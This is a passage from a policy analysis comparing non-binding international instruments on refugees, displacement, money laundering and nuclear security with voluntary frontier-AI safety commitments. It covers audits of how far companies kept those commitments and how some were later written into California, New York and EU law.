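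The hardest test came when Venezuela's economy and political order collapsed. *The 40 years of the Cartagena Declaration on Refugees* reports that almost 7 million people had to leave, 5.75 million of them for other countries in the region. In 2019 UNHCR advised that most of them needed protection as refugees under the Cartagena criteria, but by mid-2020 only Mexico and Brazil had applied the wider definition to them. Brazil's refugee committee had decided in June 2019 that Venezuela met the human rights clause, which allowed Brazil to recognize Venezuelans as refugees en masse that December.

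Peru has the definition in its law and received more asylum claims from Venezuelans than any other country in the region, but it left most of them undecided and offered temporary permits and visas instead. Colombia, which hosts the most Venezuelans, created a separate ten-year permit in 2021. The permit lets them work and use public services, so a Venezuelan who has one in Bogotá may well be better off than one who has waited years in Lima for an asylum decision.

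Governments had reasons to prefer permits to refugee status. Refugee status bars a state from sending people back and is hard to withdraw, whereas a government can set the terms of a permit and change them later. Officials can also issue permits much faster than they can decide asylum claims one by one. The permits may also reflect what some scholars call a "spirit of Cartagena", a regional habit of solidarity, but Colombia had practical reasons to register people who were already there and unlikely to leave. The declaration changed national laws in much of Latin America, but most governments avoided applying those laws when millions of people qualified at once.

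### The Guiding Principles and the Kampala Convention

A person who flees a war but stays inside their own country is not a refugee under any legal definition. In 1998 Francis Deng, the UN Secretary-General's representative on internally displaced people, presented 30 Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement to the UN Commission on Human Rights. A team of lawyers had written them. Governments did not negotiate or sign the text, and the commission merely took note of it.

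The lawyers took existing human rights law and the laws of war, and spelled out what these require when people have lost their homes. Under the principles, a government must not displace people arbitrarily. It must make sure that displaced people have food, shelter and basic medical care, replace their lost documents, and let them choose whether to go home, stay where they are or settle elsewhere in the country. Because nobody had to bargain over the wording, the principles are more definite than most of the migration compact, but they also lacked official support until 2005, when leaders at a UN summit recognised them as an important international framework.

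Colombia shows how a court can give such a text force. The country passed a law on displaced people in 1997, before the Guiding Principles existed, but the state did little of what the law required. In 2004 the Constitutional Court ruled that the treatment of displaced people was so poor that it amounted to an "unconstitutional state of affairs". The judges used the principles to work out what the constitution required, ordered the government to match its budget to its duties, and held follow-up hearings for years. Spending on displaced people increased several-fold. The principles deserve only part of the credit, because the court's power came from the constitution.

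Elsewhere the principles became law more directly. Peru passed an act based on them in 2004 and Kenya did so in 2012. In 2006 a group of states in Africa's Great Lakes region signed a protocol that obliged them to adopt the principles. In 2009, eleven years after the principles were presented, the African Union adopted the Kampala Convention, a treaty that repeats their definition of internal displacement almost word for word. It came into force in December 2012, and more than 30 of the union's 55 members have ratified it. In the field of displacement, this is probably the clearest case of hardening, where a non-binding standard becomes binding law.

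Implementation has been much slower than ratification. In December 2018, six years after the convention came into force, Niger became the first country to pass a national law to carry it out. Nigeria ratified in 2012 but adopted a national policy only in 2021. The parties held their first conference to review the convention only in 2017, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty. The number of displaced people inside African countries roughly tripled between 2009 and 2023, to about 35 million. Wars in countries such as Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo explain most of that increase, so it does not show that the convention failed, but governments took on duties to a rapidly growing number of people without any new source of funding.

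### The Financial Action Task Force's list

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, which is disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. It has 39 members and no founding treaty. Its 40 non-binding Recommendations call on governments to criminalise money laundering and the financing of terrorism, to make banks check who their customers are, and to collect reports of suspicious payments. Nearly every other country belongs to a regional body that applies the same standards.

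FATF's members did not agree at first on naming countries. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, recount that in 1991 the members could not even agree on a list of countries with good systems. FATF began naming countries with bad systems in 2000, stopped adding names after 2002 and dropped that process in 2006, partly because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund strongly criticised it. The present system dates from February 2010.

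The FATF process begins with an evaluation, in which experts from other governments visit a country and grade both its laws and how well they work. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives the thresholds for entering review, such as getting one of the two lowest grades on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations, or on three of six that FATF considers essential. A country that enters review has a year to improve. If it does too little, FATF agrees an action plan with the government and puts the country on a public list of places "under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. FATF updates the list every February, June and October and states what each country still has to do.

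A separate blacklist is for the worst cases. It contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, but FATF asks its members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The grey list carries no formal restrictions. In June 2026 it had 22 jurisdictions, including Kenya, Kuwait, Monaco and Vietnam, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). In October FATF removed four of them, including Monaco, and warned Vietnam about slow reform, as Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported for Reuters.

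By October 2024, FATF had publicly named 112 jurisdictions, and 85 of them had made the required reforms and come off the list. These are FATF's own figures, repeated in *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency.

### What Morse's study found

The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and a later book that FATF's list works through banks. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen risky customers, but nobody can say exactly which countries are risky. The list gives banks a simple measure they can build into their risk models. They then delay payments to and from listed countries, charge more for them or stop doing business there. Banks in those countries suffer and press their governments to pass the laws FATF wants.

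To test this, Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted strong laws against financing terrorism. In 2009, before the first list, about 20 per cent of the countries that FATF never listed had such a law, and none of those it later listed did. Sixty months after listing, almost all listed countries had one. Over the same length of time, an unlisted country's chance of having one was only about 25 per cent. In a talk on the book, Morse said that listed countries were eight times more likely than others to adopt such a law, and that the countries most dependent on cross-border banking complied fastest. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, moved more slowly than many listed countries.

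A weak law on terrorist financing is one of the failings that can put a country on FATF's list, which helps to explain why none of the listed countries had a strong one in 2009. This selection should make the list look less effective than it is, because countries with weak institutions and little interest in the subject would normally reform later than others. A more serious problem is that the same countries may also have faced other pressures at the same time, such as advice from the World Bank or direct demands from the United States. These pressures seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 25 per cent and almost all.

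The dates provide further evidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council passed a binding resolution ordering every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Eight years later, by Morse's count, only about 20 countries had strong laws on it. Around six years after that, more than 100 did. The legal duty stayed the same throughout, but in 2010 FATF began publicly naming countries.

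### Whether listing really costs money

Researchers disagree about how much financial harm a listing does. Morse found that foreign banks reduced their lending to listed countries. Case-Ruchala and Nance reran the analysis and noticed that, because of missing data, Morse's statistical model included only 10 of the 47 countries FATF had listed from 2010 to 2015. When they restored all 47 by dropping the control variables with missing data, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. They also found no effect on foreign purchases of shares and bonds.

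Their test also has a weakness, because a comparison without controls can miss a real effect as well as show a false one. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, uses richer data and two methods. The first estimates how far financial flows in the months around a listing departed from what would be expected given the country's economy and world markets. The second looks for a sudden break on the day FATF published its decision. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP under the first method and by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points under the second. Outflows changed less. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in those most open to trade.

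These results conflict less than they seem to. A fall of one or two per cent of quarterly GDP in new inflows matters to a finance minister, but it could easily be hidden by the normal variation in total bank lending to 47 very different countries. Listing most likely does moderate harm on average and serious harm to some countries. Governments may also act because they fear a greater loss than they would suffer. Banks in the Philippines, for example, lost little foreign lending when the country was first listed and a great deal when FATF threatened to move it to a worse category. The firms that handle money sent home by Filipino workers then lobbied for reform.

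### Strong laws and weak screening

The list has changed laws far more than what banks do. A review by FATF found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its 40 Recommendations into law. But according to a summary of the review on the legal news site JD Supra, the 120 countries assessed largely treated the changes as a box-ticking exercise. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96 per cent of states comply wholly or largely with the recommendation to criminalise money laundering. Yet field experiments show that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst.

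Nobody knows whether there is less money laundering as a result, because there are no good figures on how much there is. Morse reports that countries with comprehensive laws later have fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks. She says the link may not be causal, because a government that passes such a law is probably taking other measures too. FATF has responded by grading results as well as laws, and its latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, gives more weight to results.

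The list also does damage that FATF did not intend. Some banks find it cheaper to leave a poor country than to check its customers, and for a time no foreign bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru. When a country leaves the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflow returns, according to Lagarda and Verastegui, probably because banks are slow to rebuild closed relationships. Fairness is also a problem, because fewer than 40 members write rules for the whole world, and a small island with little financial crime has to pass the same laws as a banking centre.

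### The Nuclear Security Summits

In April 2010 Barack Obama invited the leaders of 46 other countries to Washington to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. The leaders' joint statements bound no one and were fairly general. The more important commitments were those each government brought with it, which diplomats called "house gifts". A government might promise to ship out its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, or to convert a research reactor to safer fuel. From 2012 groups of states also made joint promises, known as "gift baskets".

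Many of these promises were easy to check, such as a promise to give up uranium, and the next summit was never more than about two years away. At the first summit, some 30 countries made more than 60 promises, and outside analysts judged that governments had kept about 80 per cent of them by the second. The American government later counted more than 260 national promises from the first three summits and found that countries had carried out nearly three-quarters of them by 2016. The comparable share in the refugee compact's register was 20 per cent after six years.

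Ukraine is the best evidence that the summits changed a decision. The United States had tried for years to persuade Ukraine to give up its highly enriched uranium. On the first day of the 2010 summit, Ukraine's president agreed to do so by the next one, and the last shipment left in March 2012, days before the Seoul summit. The United States paid for much of the work and helped build a new research facility in Kharkiv. The offer of money and the deadline came at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more, but the timing is difficult to explain without the summits.

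The overall total is less persuasive evidence that the summits changed practice. Obama said in 2016 that the participants had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from over 50 facilities in 30 countries. But the American programme that did most of this work began in 2004, and Romania and Libya had given up their last highly enriched uranium in 2009, before the first summit.

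In 1992 more than 50 countries had at least a kilogram of nuclear material usable in weapons. By the start of 2012 there were 32, a fall of about one a year. Seven more countries cleared out their stocks over the next two years, leaving 25. The number fell only to 24 by 2016 and 22 by 2018, and then stopped falling. The fastest fall came in the middle of the summit years, so the summits may have speeded up removals. Obama's 2009 goal of securing all vulnerable material within four years, and the budget that came with it, may also explain the faster fall. The summits were part of the same campaign, so their separate effect is probably smaller than the full increase in pace.

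The slowdown began before the summits ended, which suggests that the countries most willing to give up their weapons-usable material had done so by 2014. The countries that still had material included the states with nuclear weapons. The summits dealt almost entirely with civilian stocks, but more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable material belongs to military programmes. Russia, which has one of the largest stocks, did not attend the 2016 summit.

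The summits did contribute to binding law. In 2005, states had agreed on an amendment to strengthen the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material, but it needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties, and fewer than 40 had ratified it by the first summit. Leaders urged one another to ratify it at each summit, and it came into force in May 2016, five weeks after the last one.

After 2016 the work passed to ordinary diplomacy. A contact group of officials meets every year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, holds a ministerial conference every three or four years. These meetings are open to many more states but attract fewer leaders, so a minister who arrives without a promise is unlikely to embarrass a president. The 2024 conference ended without an agreed declaration. By 2023 independent assessments found that security was worsening in some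 countries with nuclear material. But the material that countries had already sent abroad did not come back. A government that reverses its policy after the meetings stop cannot easily recover uranium that another country has diluted.

### A binding treaty that destination countries avoided

The Migrant Workers Convention is legally binding and has not done better than the compacts, which suggests that lack of legal force is not their main weakness. The General Assembly adopted the Convention in December 1990. It entitles migrant workers to the same pay and conditions as citizens and to emergency medical care, even if they have no legal right to be in the country, and it forbids collective expulsion. A committee of independent experts examines reports from the states that have joined.

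The convention needed only 20 ratifications to come into force, but it did not get them until 2003. About 60 states have now joined, most of them countries that migrants leave, though a few, such as Argentina and Turkey, also host many migrants. The Gulf monarchies, Australia, the United States, Canada and every EU country have not joined. Enforcement is weak even among the parties. A procedure for individual complaints can start only once ten states accept it, and three decades after the vote too few had done so.

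Germany and Canada refused the convention but voted for the migration compact, which left them free to decide what to do. Destination governments also had practical objections to the convention, including that it gives rights to people in an irregular situation and duplicates other treaties. The convention therefore did not bind the states that would have had to change the most to meet its main terms. As von Stein's work on the International Monetary Fund would suggest, when states are free to refuse a treaty, those that join may mostly be the ones that expect little trouble from it.

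### Five features compared

The table compares all these instruments with the two compacts.

| | Precise promises | Outside checking | Cost for failure | Money for those who comply | Route into law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena Declaration | Yes, a legal definition | No | No | No | Yes, in 15 countries |
| Guiding Principles | Fairly | Weak | Only where a court imposes one | Little | Yes, national laws and the Kampala Convention |
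| FATF recommendations | Yes | Yes, by other governments | Yes, through banks | Little beyond technical help | Yes, in most countries |
| Nuclear Security Summits | Yes, each state chose its own | Partly, since removals were visible | Embarrassment in front of other leaders | Yes, mainly American | Partly, through an amended treaty |
| Migrant Workers Convention | Yes | Yes, by a committee | Little | No | Binding, but only on those that join |
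| Migration compact | Rarely | No | No | A small fund | Some national plans, few clear cases in law |
| Refugee compact | In some pledges | No, states report on themselves | No | Sometimes, mostly from the World Bank | Some host-country reforms with other causes |

The four instruments that had an effect all gave governments fairly exact instructions, and all entered law in some form. That was enough to change statutes, but where a reform was expensive or unwelcome, practice changed much less unless a government also stood to gain or lose something. Most of Latin America avoided applying the Cartagena definition to Venezuelans, and African governments have been slow to carry out the Kampala Convention. By contrast, countries on FATF's list feared harm to their banks, and Ukraine received a research facility. Downs and colleagues' argument about deep agreements would predict this pattern.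 The refugee compact also fits it, since its best results came in countries where the World Bank paid for reform, as donors had already done under the Jordan Compact.

The comparison is biased because these four instruments were chosen for having had an effect. Other precise texts with a route into law may have achieved nothing, and seven cases are too few to show which feature matters most. But the Migrant Workers Convention shows that an instrument with precise wording, expert review and legal force can still fail when the states that matter most stay out.

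Both FATF and the nuclear summits also began with a limited group. FATF started with 16 members, including the G7 countries, and the first summit brought together 47 countries. Neither had to find wording that more than 190 states could accept. FATF was then able to extend its rules to everyone else because almost every country needs access to foreign banks. Governments that want other states to take in refugees or stop detaining migrants have no comparable leverage except aid, which most of the richest destination countries do not depend on.

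## AI commitments made so far and how far they were kept

Since 2023, governments and companies have made non-binding promises about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many companies have kept the less demanding promises, such as publishing a safety policy, but several have weakened the most demanding one, to stop work on a model they could not make safe. Company safety policies have also influenced the law in California, New York and the European Union.

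### The promises in order

| | Who joined | What they promised | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | Nobody |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU | To identify shared risks and cooperate on them | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish a safety framework and follow it | No official body |
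| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN General Assembly | Among much else, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | Governments, at a later review |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | To make AI inclusive, ethical and safe | Nobody |
| Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | Any developer that files a report | To answer questions about its safety practices | Readers, since the OECD publishes the reports |

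The companies that signed the White House text said they would follow it until regulations covered the same issues. The first seven promised to apply it to models more powerful than any then on the market. That would have exempted a company whose next model still trailed the industry leader. When eight more signed in September 2023, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

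The first in a series of AI summits, held in Britain, produced the Bletchley Declaration. Tech Monitor describes the commitments companies made at the second summit, in Seoul, as building on that declaration. The companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below them. They were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. They also promised transparency, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* notes that they can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree.

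Government support has shifted from summit to summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, China declined to sign the Seoul declaration but signed the one in Paris. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign in Paris, although the British government had started the summit series.

The Hiroshima framework grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries wrote in 2023. Developers fill in a questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incidents. By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed substantive reports, while Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had filed none, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group. The index tracks several voluntary commitments by companies, but none from the Paris summit or the fourth summit,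 which India hosted in February 2026.

### What the UN Dialogue produced

Governments kept one promise in the Global Digital Compact within a year. IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* reports that in August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Secretary-General then called for candidates for the scientific panel. The compact probably caused this, because governments created both bodies to carry it out. But governments give up very little by agreeing to hold meetings.

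Almost every government had a chance to speak when the Dialogue first met, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, though counts of attendance differ. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries.

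The scientific panel presented a preliminary report, which 40 independent experts had completed in three months. In it, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

The meeting's written result was an 18-page summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which they released on 8 September. Like UNHCR's recommendations after the 2025 refugee review, the summary commits no government to anything. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

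- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh the opportunities against the risks;
- the need to narrow gaps in computing power, data and skills;
- respect for human rights, and especially the protection of children;
- international cooperation, with the UN as a place to meet.

Participants may not have fully converged on the third. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Turkey or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did refer to them. Participants also said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. According to the analysis, real commitments are most likely on wider access to AI.

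The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects the session's co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priority areas. The President of the General Assembly appointed them on 16 October, less than seven months before the session, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

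### How sixteen companies scored on the White House promises

The most careful audit of any AI commitment so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each using words from the original text. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the words required, and otherwise zero. Two researchers separately scored 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The audit used evidence up to 31 December 2024.

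The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence.

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | All 16 companies |
| Mark or trace AI-made sound and images | 92 per cent on average |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34 per cent on average; 8 companies scored zero |
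| Protect model weights from theft | 17 per cent on average; 11 companies scored zero |
| Share information with government | 2 companies |
| Test for every type of risk named in the text | 2 companies |
| Help citizens understand the technology | No company |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's controls, so theft could defeat most other safeguards. The 17 per cent average probably makes security look worse than it was. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models, and a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. The zeros for rewarding outsiders who report flaws are harder to excuse, because such rewards work only if outsiders know about them.

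The high score for marking AI-made content is also misleading. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of these got full marks because the promise did not apply to them. The other eight still averaged 84 per cent. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies that want to sell a model would do that anyway.

The scores measure published evidence, and companies had promised to publish only some of what they did, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. But the scoring was lenient where the commitments were vague. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

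The study does not show whether the promises changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the text better. Von Stein found the same difficulty in judging the effect of the International Monetary Fund's rules. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each promise six months after making it, partly to show what they would not have done without it.

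### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

The main promise at Seoul is easier to check, because a company either has a public safety framework or does not. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025):

| When | Companies |
|---|---|
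| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| By March 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon; xAI in draft |
| Later in 2025 | Nvidia; xAI's final version |

Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also counts IBM and Samsung as not having kept the commitment. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the six included all three Chinese signatories. In July 2026 Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published, according to the Future of Life Institute.

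A rate of 60 per cent is three times the share of refugee pledges that UNHCR counts as fulfilled, but a company can fulfil this promise by putting a document on its website. The signatories had also promised what the document would contain. By METR's reading, nine of the twelve frameworks include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (such as helping a novice make a biological weapon) at which the company must add safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. Only six set both kinds of condition, namely those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So fewer than a third of the signatories had put in writing their whole promise not to develop or deploy a model that was too dangerous.

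*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare the same twelve documents with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. These industries have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are unsurprising. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that many companies could have promised more.

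Most frameworks leave major steps, including a pause in development, to the company's discretion by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". All scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Outside checks are rare. G42, an Emirati company, promises a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promises an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures. For most of the others, outsiders have to rely on what the company chooses to publish to judge whether it kept its commitments.

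### How companies loosened their promises

xAI weakened its framework between the draft of February 2025 and the version of August. In the draft it had committed to let outside experts test its safeguards. The later version says only that it "may" show them unredacted documents. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and this too became something it may do. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

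Anthropic made a larger change. Its September 2023 policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of capability, and a pause if the company could not put them in place. Anthropic (2026) dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. The company gave three main reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

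The old promise had been weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, notes that the first version already had an escape clause, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version widened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but on balance they still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

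Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It will also publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, and a list of safety goals on which it will grade its own progress. This gives outsiders more information, but it looks much like reporting under the compacts, because the company sets the goals, judges whether it has met them and decides what to leave out of the published version.

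According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn their pledges to pause unilaterally by July 2026. Including Anthropic, four of the six companies whose frameworks had covered both development and release had done so. We would expect this from Downs and colleagues' argument about deep agreements, since a company that pauses could lose its place in the market. Companies have kept publishing frameworks, which carries no such risk.

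These changes also make compliance harder to judge. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy before reaching the levels at which the harder requirements would have applied, so it never had to break them. A company that revises each promise before it becomes hard to keep can always report full compliance. An auditor therefore needs dated copies of the old versions, as with UNHCR's archived pledges.

### Whether signing at Seoul made a difference

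Three of the twelve companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had a framework before they signed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the Seoul commitments as drawing on these frameworks, so the main promise did not lead the three companies to do anything new. Google DeepMind might be a partial exception, because it published its first version only days before the summit and may have wanted to have it ready in time.

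The other nine published after Seoul, and the dates suggest that the deadline mattered. Six of them published a framework or a draft in early 2025, around the time of the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February. This timing is consistent with companies being concerned about their reputations. In METR's December 2025 count, every company with a framework had signed the Seoul commitments.

There are other possible causes. Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging competitors to adopt similar ones. Companies that sell in Europe also knew that EU rules on general-purpose models would apply from August 2025, and might have written frameworks to prepare. That explanation fits Meta less well, since it published a framework but declined to sign the EU's code of practice. Without Seoul, some of the nine would probably have published later and a few perhaps never, but the record doesn't show how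 many.

It is much less clear that Seoul changed how companies build or release models. Anthropic's policy is the best example of one that affected practice. To comply with its own rules, the company developed filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it turned on the full set of stricter safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, though outsiders can test the filters in its products. The rules date from 2023, before Seoul, so Seoul did not cause the change. To show that any of the nine later frameworks changed practice, an auditor would need a case in which the framework delayed a release or forced a company to add an unplanned safeguard.

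### From company policy to law

Anthropic published the first of these voluntary policies in September 2023, and two years later California's governor signed SB 53, a law based on the same idea. By comparison, eleven years passed between the Guiding Principles on displacement and the Kampala Convention.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework.

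The European Union's binding rules are in the AI Act, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models must define measurable risk tiers and submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Because the framework goes to regulators, Mistral may have one that the public cannot see.

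The laws also cover a point on which the voluntary promises had done badly, which is telling the government when something goes wrong:

| | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

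OpenAI had scored higher than any other company on the White House promises, but in the Future of Life Institute's survey it reported no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body. The state laws now require every developer they cover to do so, including those that never signed a voluntary commitment.

The wording of the laws suggests that their drafters borrowed from companies' frameworks. METR prints clauses from SB 53 and the EU code beside passages from the frameworks, and they share parts such as thresholds, safeguards that depend on a model's capabilities, and security for model weights. Williams and Freund say the frameworks served as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Anthropic, which has an interest in taking credit, says more cautiously that the principles behind them "helped to inform" early policy. The case resembles the Cartagena Declaration, a non-binding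 text whose refugee definition many states later wrote into law.

The Seoul commitments probably deserve less credit. California legislators introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the summit. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, but the governor vetoed it that September. EU institutions agreed on the main duties in the AI Act in December 2023. In both places, the decision to regulate came before Seoul but after Anthropic's first policy. Seoul may still have helped the laws, because by 2025 most leading American developers had a framework, and it is harder for a company to call a legal duty unworkable when it is already doing much the same thing.

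Turning AI commitments into law has a weakness that the Cartagena Declaration did not have. Latin American governments copied a fixed refugee definition, whereas SB 53 leaves much of a framework's content to the company. Because a developer can be fined for violating its framework, it has a reason to promise less and write vaguely. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, alongside a more ambitious policy that it can change at will.

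## When a compact is enough for an AI risk, and when it is not

A compact like those on migration and refugees suits some AI risks much better than others. Without any threat of punishment, developers could probably agree on a common form for reporting accidents. Agreeing on a limit to how powerful their next models may be is harder, because a company that respects the limit may fall behind one that does not. The record of the two compacts, and of the older instruments that did better, suggests five questions for telling such cases apart.

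### Five questions to ask about a risk

1. Does each party gain by complying even if others do not? A company that stops thieves from copying its model benefits whether or not its rivals do the same.
2. Can outsiders see a breach? Foreign inspectors can watch a shipment of uranium leave a country, but nobody outside a company sees a safety test that its staff skipped.
3. How much harm can one defector do? One breach may be a nuisance, or it may undo what everyone else achieved.
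4. How fast does the thing governed change? The answer determines how often the parties need to meet and whether a number written into the text will still make sense when they do.
5. Is there money or market access to attach? The Financial Action Task Force changed laws with a non-binding list because banks treated listed countries as risky.

A compact is enough when each party gains by complying and a single breach does limited harm. If parties would gain by cheating, a compact can still work only if outsiders can see breaches and somebody penalizes them. A company that looked only at its profits would comply when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeded the gain from cheating. If cheating is worth $100 million and outsiders notice one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed $400 million. If they notice one in two, it has to exceed only $200 million. A compact is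 not enough when one breach could cause enormous or irreversible harm, because a penalty would come too late. Somebody needs the power to stop the breach in advance, and no compact provides that.

This is a rough procedure drawn from a handful of cases, and people will disagree about some of the answers. These are the most plausible ones for three AI risks:

| | Sharing incident reports | Testing before release | Limits on training much stronger models |
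|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from complying alone | Some | Some | Little, and a large commercial loss |
| Visibility of a breach | Good only if an outsider is affected | Good for the release, poor for the tests | Poor |
| Harm one defector can do | Usually limited | Possibly large | Possibly irreversible |
| Speed of change | Slow for the reporting form | Months | Months |
| Money or market access | Fines under state laws | Export controls, access to markets | Chips and markets, if governments act together |
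| Is a compact enough? | For a common form and exchange across borders | For shared methods only | No |

### What a four-year review would miss

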